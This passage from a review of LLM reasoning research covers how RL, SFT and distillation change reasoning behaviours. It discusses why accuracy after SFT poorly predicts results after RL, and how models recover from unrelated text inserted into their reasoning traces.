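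The effect of RL depended on the task. Training on the Game of 24 lengthened the jumps of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, while training on mathematics shortened those of an 8-billion-parameter model and raised its success rate. The longer jumps are compatible with the results of Matsutani and colleagues, who measured variety across responses, because a model can try more approaches within each response even as its responses become more alike.

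The best structure depends on the task. Zeng and colleagues sampled three responses per question and selected one by its jump distance. On the Game of 24, selecting the response with the longest jump distance gave QwQ-32B an accuracy of 82%, compared with 76% for majority voting. On Sudoku, selecting the one with the shortest gave Grok 3 Mini Beta an accuracy of 96%, compared with 91% for voting.

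All these measures depend on a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to extract the trees. Human reviewers judged about 80% of its single extractions on MATH-500 correct. On 82 Game of 24 traces with known trees, its extractions had a similarity of 0.94 to the true pattern of moves, compared with 0.67 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini had written the first drafts of those traces, which may have raised its score. Even so, the gap is large enough that if two studies used different extractors, the effect could be mistaken for a difference between recipes.

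### Behaviours that become more common

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) ask whether reasoning training encourages the behaviours that accompany correct answers. They compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned models, 15 in all, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o labelled 15,282 traces from six tests for nine behaviours. For each behaviour $b$, they computed what they call its lift:

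$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ absent}).$$

The frequencies below are ranges across tests, except for calibration, where they come from MATH-500:

| Behaviour | Reasoning models | Comparison models | Lift, text models | Lift, vision-language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 points | −16.1 points |
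| Testing hypotheses | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +20.1 |
| Confidence calibration | 66.1% | 67.9% | +79.6 | +72.2 |

Reasoning models acknowledged uncertainty three to seven times as often as the comparison models, but traces containing such acknowledgements were correct less often. Calibrated traces, in which the expressed certainty fits the strength of the reasoning, were no more common in reasoning models, although calibration had one of the highest lifts. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that reasoning training doesn't preferentially increase the behaviours most closely associated with success.

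The extra hesitation can appear before any RL. Nyandwi and colleagues tested two versions of OLMo-3-7B trained only with SFT, one on reasoning traces and one on ordinary instructions. Acknowledgments of uncertainty appeared in 33.1% of the reasoning version's traces, and self-corrections appeared in 34.5%. Each appeared in 1.0% of the instruction version's traces.

### Question difficulty and circular labels

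Doubt can have a negative lift even if it does no harm, because models express more doubt on hard questions. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. It expresses doubt in 20% of its traces on easy questions and 80% on hard ones, and the doubt has no effect on its answers. Traces with doubt are then right 42% of the time and traces without it 78%, so the lift is −36 points.

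Nyandwi and colleagues controlled for difficulty by sampling eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems and comparing traces of the same problem. With this control, the reasoning model's traces that acknowledged uncertainty were about as accurate as those that didn't (+0.6 points), but the instruction-tuned model's were still less accurate (−9.4 points).

Controlling for difficulty weakens their main conclusion. With that control, self-correction in the reasoning model was associated with a gain of 26.7 points, close to the 30.5 points for calibration. So at least one behaviour that reasoning training strongly amplifies is a good sign of success on questions of equal difficulty. Its lower lift across all questions makes sense, because traces with self-correction usually contain a mistake. Among traces with a detected failure, those with self-correction were 39 points more likely to recover.

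The calibration result has a more serious problem, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer while labelling and could mark a confident wrong answer as overconfident simply because it was wrong. Text-model traces with the calibration label were right 99.6% of the time. A calibration label should not track correctness this closely, since a model that expresses honest uncertainty about a hard question is calibrated even when its answer is wrong. Nyandwi and colleagues point out that the label was rare on lucky guesses (3.4%) and common on sound traces (95.9%), so it must capture more than the answer. But GPT-4o also decided which traces were sound. The label is probably close to a general judgement that the reasoning was good, so rewarding it would mostly reward GPT-4o's approval.

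The labels that describe visible actions are more trustworthy. Three other judges agreed reasonably well with GPT-4o and one another on acknowledging uncertainty (kappa 0.71 to 0.79), but less on testing hypotheses (0.51 to 0.59). Even when the judges agree, they could all be making the same mistake, such as treating a rhetorical "let me double-check" as a real check.

### Choosing the labels

A fixed list of behaviours can also miss what distinguishes two models. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, had a language model compare pairs of traces and propose its own labels. A simple classifier then used the labels to predict which model had written a new trace, and when it was wrong, the language model proposed more labels. The classifier was 80–100% accurate for models that differed substantially in size, base family or specialism. In comparisons of Qwen3 models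 of different sizes, it was on average 11.7 points more accurate than a classifier using a fixed list written by researchers.

Some of the new labels described habits that few researchers would have thought to count. Two text-only models wrote out the structural formulas of molecules to examine their bonds, and smaller models reasoned in circles, repeating the same evaluation. Models from the same base family were harder to tell apart, so a habit that seems to come from a training recipe may instead come from the base model.

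### Training on incorrect traces

Counting behaviours shows what changed, but not whether the change produced the gain. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the training data to address this. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics questions. Of these, 22,222 reached the right answer and 25,778 reached a wrong one. They then fine-tuned base models on one set or the other.

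On five mathematics benchmarks, models trained only on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. They achieved 94.7% of the gain in accuracy, which is a better measure because it excludes the accuracy the models had before training. On tests of science, coding and general knowledge, the average difference between the two groups of models was about one point.

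Qwen3-4B-Base answered 13.1% of its training questions correctly before training, 36.4% after training on correct solutions and 34.6% after training on incorrect ones. If the model trained on incorrect solutions had mainly memorised their answers, it would have done worse on these questions.

With the total number of sampled solutions fixed, training on 500 different questions worked about as well as training on 16,000. Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation mainly teaches a model how to organise a solution and, to a lesser extent, new facts.

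That is plausible for these models, but "incorrect" here means only that the final answer was wrong. A solution with nine sound steps and one arithmetic slip still has nine correct steps to learn from. The result therefore doesn't show that the content of the steps is irrelevant, and in the iGSM experiments, traces from unrelated problems did not appear to help. A better test would vary the share of wrong steps while keeping length and style the same.

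Part of the gain may come from learning to finish responses and present answers properly, rather than from better reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a coding benchmark rose from 5.6% to 29.4% after training on correct mathematics solutions and to 28.0% after training on incorrect ones. Mathematics problems seem unlikely to have taught the model that much programming, but incorrect solutions can teach it to finish and present an answer as well as correct ones can.

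### Self-distillation and lost doubt

Training on correct traces can also harm a model. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, but with extra information in its prompt, usually a correct solution. With the solution available, the teacher expresses little uncertainty, so the student learns to write confidently even when it doesn't have the solution.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured this with ten marker words, such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". They gave DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model 100 problems that it usually failed, with different amounts of help. The last column divides their word counts by length:

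| In the prompt | Correct | Average tokens | Marker words | Marker words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Question and the solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Question and the full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

When the model saw the full solution, it used the marker words 95% less, mostly because its traces were shorter. Per token, the marker words were about a third as common.

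Kim, Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses. Training on responses written without help lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on responses written after seeing the solution lowered it to 20.2%, and lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 92.2% to 65.5%.

They attribute the fall to the loss of expressed uncertainty. The guided responses were also about a sixth as long as the others, and a model that has seen the solution can write down the right substitution without showing how to find it. Either difference could harm a student that has to search for the solution itself.

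Training on the student's own responses gave a similar result. Self-distillation from a teacher that saw the full solution lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. Accuracy fell less when the teacher saw the solution without its reasoning trace. *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method, also lists what the teacher sees as one of three influences on such collapses. The other two are which tokens receive the training signal and how the teacher changes over time.

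A model can use fewer marker words without reasoning worse. GRPO also made them rarer in Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy stayed largely stable. In chemistry, self-distillation shortened the responses and quickly raised the score. Kim, Luo and colleagues think confident reasoning works when the training questions cover a narrow range and the test resembles them, but fails on unfamiliar problems, where the model has to notice that an approach isn't working.

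A companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), tested the value of doubt more directly. It took failed responses from two base models, cut them off partway and added a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" before letting the model continue. This recovered around 15% of the failures. When a response was cut 90% of the way through and nothing was added, the model almost never recovered.

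Every response here had already failed, so an interruption couldn't spoil a correct answer, unlike in the experiment where forcing "Wait" by rule lowered accuracy. The two results therefore only seem to conflict. In ordinary traces, the risk of spoiling a correct answer is large. When four reasoning models questioned a step without any visible error, GPT-5 judged the trace to be wrong only 24.4% of the time on average. A count of "wait" gives the same weight to justified and unjustified doubts, so it can't show whether a recipe has made a model better at finding its mistakes.

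## What accuracy fails to predict about robustness and further training

Pass@k curves, entropy measurements and labelled steps all require far more resources than an accuracy score. They are most useful if they predict something practical that accuracy does not, such as how much a model will gain from further training, whether it can recover from misleading text in its trace, or which model's traces make the best training data.

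### Scores before and after RL

Developers often run SFT before RLVR, sometimes with a different team for each stage. The obvious checkpoint to hand over for RLVR is the one with the highest accuracy after SFT. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether that checkpoint also does best after RL. They trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters and mostly averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

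Higher accuracy after SFT often did not predict higher accuracy after RL. Repeating the same SFT examples for more epochs kept raising accuracy, but models trained with heavy repetition gained less from RL. In one comparison using Llama3-8B-Instruct, a model trained on varied, unrepeated examples scored 5 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on repeated examples before RL, but about 6 points higher after it. A little repetition still helped in most experiments, where two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

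Short examples were similarly misleading. Training on the shortest traces raised accuracy faster than training on a random selection, probably because short traces resemble what the model already writes. But the final score after RL was clearly lower. Most kinds of SFT substantially raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base, but after RL the model did no better, or did worse, than if it had skipped SFT.

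Accuracy after SFT is still, on the whole, a fair guide to accuracy after RL. *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* (2026) cites earlier work in which a stronger SFT model consistently finished higher after large-scale RL. The results of Kang and colleagues partly agree, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 to 0.8 between accuracy after SFT and accuracy after RL. But accuracy can be a poor guide when checkpoints differ in how many times they were trained on the same data or in how long the examples were.

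### Held-out loss and pass@64

One proposed predictor is pass@k at a large k, because GRPO learns only from questions that get both right and wrong responses. The two invented recipes both scored 50%, but recipe A solves each question either always or never, so GRPO can't learn from any of them. Recipe B solves each question half the time, so 99% of its groups of eight responses include both right and wrong ones.

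The other predictor is the loss on reasoning examples left out of SFT. As a model repeats its training data, its accuracy can keep rising while this loss rises too, a sign that it is memorising the examples. The table shows how well each measure ranked the SFT checkpoints by their accuracy after RL, where 1 is a perfect ranking:

| What varied in SFT | Base model | Accuracy | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
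|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and epochs | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss is missing from the last two rows because it isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different datasets. A model may have a high loss only because the held-out examples are unlike its training data.

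Kang and colleagues also predicted the final scores themselves, by fitting a line to some of the checkpoints and testing it on the others. For Mistral models trained on varying amounts of data, accuracy explained 29% of the variance in final scores, pass@64 57%, and held-out loss 79%. These figures varied a lot depending on which checkpoints they used for the fit.

The rankings are impressive, but they rest on two base models and only 10 to 17 SFT checkpoints per test. Kang and colleagues left Qwen3-4B-Base out of the prediction tests because its checkpoints' final results were so close. They also fitted a separate line for each base model, so the method helps choose among checkpoints from one base model but doesn't predict how a new one will respond to RL. Estimating Pass@64 also takes a lot of compute, since they sampled 256 responses per question.

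### Tests on other recipes

A stronger test is to change SFT so that it raises pass@k and see whether RL then works better. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) did this with OLMo-3-7B. Ordinary SFT keeps raising the probability of every training text, including those the model can already write. The TailSFT method compares each text's current loss with its loss before training and skips the texts in each batch whose loss has fallen most.

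This raised pass@16 in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and benchmark, with mixed effects on accuracy. They then ran GRPO from both kinds of checkpoint. In three comparisons on the MBPP+ programming test, the filtered model was less accurate before RL and more accurate after it. Each cell gives ordinary SFT first and filtered SFT second:

| SFT data | pass@1 before RL | pass@16 before RL | pass@1 after RL |
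|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode | 53.0%, 51.4% | 74.7%, 78.8% | 69.6%, 73.5% |
| Magicoder | 55.4%, 54.6% | 75.3%, 78.7% | 70.5%, 73.2% |
| OpenCodeInstruct | 58.3%, 55.8% | 81.2%, 82.4% | 74.7%, 76.3% |

The filtered models also finished ahead in both mathematics comparisons. This is good evidence that choosing an SFT method by accuracy alone can lead to the wrong choice. It is weaker evidence that pass@16 itself caused the improvement, because the filtering also changes other properties of the model and all five comparisons use the same base model.

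Malladi and colleagues also found that the two predictors can rank training recipes differently. In an artificial path-finding task, ordinary SFT had the lowest loss and the highest pass@1, but the filtered versions had much higher pass@8.

Pass@k did less well in a September 2026 comparison of ways to prepare a model for RL. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran RL on Qwen3-8B directly, after SFT on a 32-billion-parameter teacher's solutions, or after on-policy distillation from that teacher. Before RL, they estimated pass@k by sampling 64 responses to each of 1,024 questions from the RL training pool. They measured the models' predictions on a separate set of responses.

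| | No preparation | SFT | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight benchmarks, before RL | 36.5% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Average of eight benchmarks, after RL | 51.9% | 47.5% | 59.2% |
| pass@1 on the 1,024 questions | 18.4% | 29.3% | 19.3% |
| pass@64 on the 1,024 questions | 80.4% | 77.7% | 80.0% |
| Groups of eight with right and wrong responses | 53.5% | 55.7% | 54.4% |
| Same top token as the teacher | 93.6% | 94.3% | 93.8% |
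| JS divergence from the teacher | 0.0170 | 0.0172 | 0.0147 |
| Entropy at reasoning words such as "so" and "suppose" | 0.97 | 0.24 | 1.05 |

The SFT model had by far the highest pass@1 on the diagnostic questions but finished last. It also had the lowest pass@64, though its gap to the distilled model is not statistically clear. But pass@64 doesn't distinguish the distilled model from the unprepared one, even though the two finished 7.3 points apart. The share of mixed groups doesn't predict the ranking either, since the SFT model had a slightly larger share than the others. So the number of questions that give GRPO a signal at the start only partly determines the result.

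In a vision-language version of the experiment, Dong and colleagues distilled one student with the usual reverse KL, KL(student ‖ teacher), and another with forward KL, KL(teacher ‖ student). The two students again tied on pass@64, at 92.7%, so that metric couldn't predict which would do better after RL. The reverse-KL student scored higher before RL (60.7% vs. 60.2%) but lower after it (63.0% vs. 64.9%).

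Dong and colleagues suggest that on-policy distillation moves the student closer to the teacher while keeping alternatives open for RL to explore. Entropy at reasoning words fits this explanation well, since ranking the checkpoints by it gives their correct order after RL for all three text models and all four vision-language models. But the idea came from these same runs, and nobody varied entropy on its own.

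In different runs by Acikgoz and colleagues, entropy did not predict the outcome of RL. They prepared Qwen3-4B-Base for RL with either SFT or on-policy distillation and took several checkpoints from each. The SFT checkpoints started RL with slightly higher accuracy than the distilled ones, and the two groups' entropy overlapped. After 260 steps of RL, the distilled checkpoints scored 38.5–43.1% and the SFT ones 33.4–36.8%. Some SFT checkpoints started with higher entropy than distilled ones and still finished lower. The researchers measured the model's overall entropy, so entropy at reasoning words might still be a better predictor.

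Both studies found that on-policy distillation prepared a model for RL better than SFT did. This shared finding is more convincing than either study's explanation for it. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that SFT may prepare a model less well because SFT data can be very different from the responses the model writes during RL, a mismatch that on-policy distillation largely avoids.

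The size of the advantage is less certain. Dong and colleagues report one RL run from each starting point, and they stopped runs that became unstable, so the runs may differ in length. Another training run could easily reverse the 1.3-point lead over direct RL in the vision-language setting. The text result is larger and holds on all eight benchmarks, but the eight scores come from the same trained models, so they aren't independent tests.

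Among Acikgoz and colleagues' distilled checkpoints, the most accurate one before RL was also the most accurate afterwards, at 43.1%. Accuracy was a poor guide when they reversed the stages and distilled after RL. RLVR raised a student to 38.5%, only 3.6 points below its teacher, but distillation from that teacher then lowered it to 28.4%. A student that had only a little SFT before distillation started out much less accurate but reached about 35%.

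Studies differ widely in how poorly accuracy before RL predicts accuracy after it. In *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026), the method that scored lowest of five before RL, at 27.5%, scored highest after it, at 61.1%. In *PRIOR* (2026), three SFT checkpoints of a model that uses tools to examine images were up to 16 points apart, and RL brought them to within 1.5 points of each other. *PriFT* (2026) describes one SFT variant that scored well and then gained little from RL, and another that did well at both stages, so a strong SFT checkpoint isn't necessarily a bad start for RL.

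### Recovering from misleading reasoning

Accuracy tests let a model reason without interruption. In practice, a trace may also contain search results, program output or text from another model, some of it irrelevant or wrong. Li and Goyal (2026), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested whether models can ignore such text and return to the question:

1. Choose a question that the model answers correctly by itself.
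2. Cut its trace at the start, or after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length.
3. Insert the first 20% of a trace that the same model wrote for a different question.
4. Let the model continue, and check whether it still answers the original question correctly.

In one example, the problem is to solve $x = \sqrt{11-2x} + 4$, and the correct answer is 5. The inserted text is about carbon-14 dating. A distracted model continues the carbon-14 problem and answers with an age in years.

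Li and Goyal tested 15 open models on mathematics. The "shared" column uses questions that all 15 models solved eight times out of eight, and the "own" column uses questions chosen separately for each model:

| Model | Benchmark average | Recovered, shared questions | Recovered, own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% | 74.6% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 72.1% | 85.6% | 74.5% |
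| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 79.7% | 62.6% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% | 25.3% |

AM-Thinking-32B had the highest benchmark average of all 15 models and the second-worst recovery. Li and Goyal conclude that stronger models are often more fragile. In the published scores, the rank correlation between accuracy and recovery is −0.21 on mathematics and −0.40 on a similar coding test with 14 models. With so few models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. The results show that accuracy is a poor guide to recovery, but not that better models generally recover less.

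Models failed to recover partly because they lost track of the question. Recovery was lowest when the misleading text came at the start, before the model had restated the problem. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original trace, average recovery rose above 83.5% for every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B, which stayed below 60%. The length of the misleading text may also matter. The text was always a fifth of one of the model's own traces, so models that write long traces had more of it to get past.

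The 15 models differ in too many ways to show what causes poor recovery, so Li and Goyal ran controlled experiments on small Qwen2.5 models. They first distilled 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter students from three teachers. Students of AM-Thinking-32B were about as accurate on MATH-500 as students of QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, but after 300 training steps they recovered significantly less often. The weakness passed from teacher to student even though every training trace reached the right answer, so filtering by answer would not have removed it.

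Li and Goyal then trained the two AM-Thinking students further with GRPO. Accuracy rose by 5.4–7.6 points and recovery by 15.3–28.9, which closed the gap to the other students. They think RL helps because it exposes the model to its own failed attempts, whereas SFT uses only successful ones. They did not test this, and RL clearly doesn't guarantee good recovery, because AM-Thinking-32B had also been through RL after SFT.

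Training on small datasets made recovery erratic, though not always worse. Li and Goyal compared 3-billion-parameter models trained on 600 or 800 carefully selected examples with models trained on 8,000 or more. Checkpoints with nearly the same MATH-500 score could differ greatly in how often they recovered, so a developer choosing between them by accuracy would get a more or less random recovery rate.

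These experiments support running a recovery test before using a model as a teacher or mixing other text into its traces. They don't show how often the problem arises in use. Half-finished reasoning about an unrelated question, in the model's own style, is an unusual interruption, and an irrelevant search result might be easier to ignore.

### The same problems with two teachers

Checking the final answers of training traces doesn't show which traces will teach a student most, either. In an April 2026 study, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected traces for the same 500,000 or so mathematics problems from two teachers of comparable strength, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They kept only traces with correct answers and fine-tuned four base models on each set. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics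 benchmarks:

| Base model | Trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces | Trained on gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

The training loss settled at about 0.2–0.3 on the DeepSeek traces and 0.6 on the gpt-oss traces, so the students fitted the DeepSeek traces more closely even though they learned less from them. Neither longer training nor raising the token limit at test time from 32,000 to 96,000 closed the gap in accuracy. Li and colleagues tried the higher limit because the DeepSeek traces are longer, and students trained on them might have been running out of tokens.

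The difference in loss arises mostly because the DeepSeek traces contain more tokens that are almost certain, such as those in routine arithmetic. Words that steer the reasoning, such as "perhaps" and "thus", had a similar average loss in both sets after training, 1.5 for DeepSeek and 1.8 for gpt-oss. For example, suppose steering words have a loss of 1.6 and all other tokens 0.05. If steering words make up 10% of a trace, the average loss is 0.21, and if they make up 35%, it is 0.59. A student could therefore predict each kind of token equally well in both sets and still show a nearly threefold difference in loss. This illustrates why Kang and colleagues don't use held-out loss to compare datasets.

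To find out why students learned less from the DeepSeek traces, Li and colleagues had a language model label each step. In the DeepSeek traces, 33.3% of steps proposed a new idea and 62.0% continued a line of reasoning, compared with 22.5% and 74.6% in the gpt-oss traces. After proposing an idea, DeepSeek-R1 immediately proposed another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. Students learned to do the same and sometimes returned to dead ends they had already tried.

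Two experiments tested whether this branching matters. First, Li and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace and retrained two of the base models. Accuracy fell markedly with the gpt-oss traces. With the DeepSeek traces it barely changed, and on some benchmarks it rose. We would expect this if many of the DeepSeek steps were detours.

In the second experiment, they ranked the DeepSeek traces by the share of steps containing words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively", and trained on only part of the set:

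| Training traces | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All DeepSeek traces | 57.4% | 49.5% |
| 80% with the least branching | 59.4% | 51.2% |
| 80% with the most branching | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| All except the longest 20% | 54.5% | 44.4% |

Removing the traces with the most branching helped, but removing the longest ones hurt, so shorter training data doesn't explain the benefit. Expressions of doubt may still be useful, since accuracy on hard problems fell in the self-distillation experiments that made them rarer. The DeepSeek traces, by contrast, seem to have contained too many ideas that led nowhere.

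Branching explains only part of the difference between the teachers. The best filtered set raised Qwen3-8B by 2.2 points and Qwen2.5-7B by 1.8, closing about 40% and 35% of their gaps to the gpt-oss students. Li and colleagues did not report the filtering experiment for Llama3.1-8B, where the gap was 21 points.

The gap appeared in all four base models, so it is well supported. The evidence for using branching to choose training data is weaker. Li and colleagues derived the measure by comparing these two teachers, then tested it by filtering traces from one of them. A more demanding test would use it to rank several new teachers before any student had trained on their traces.
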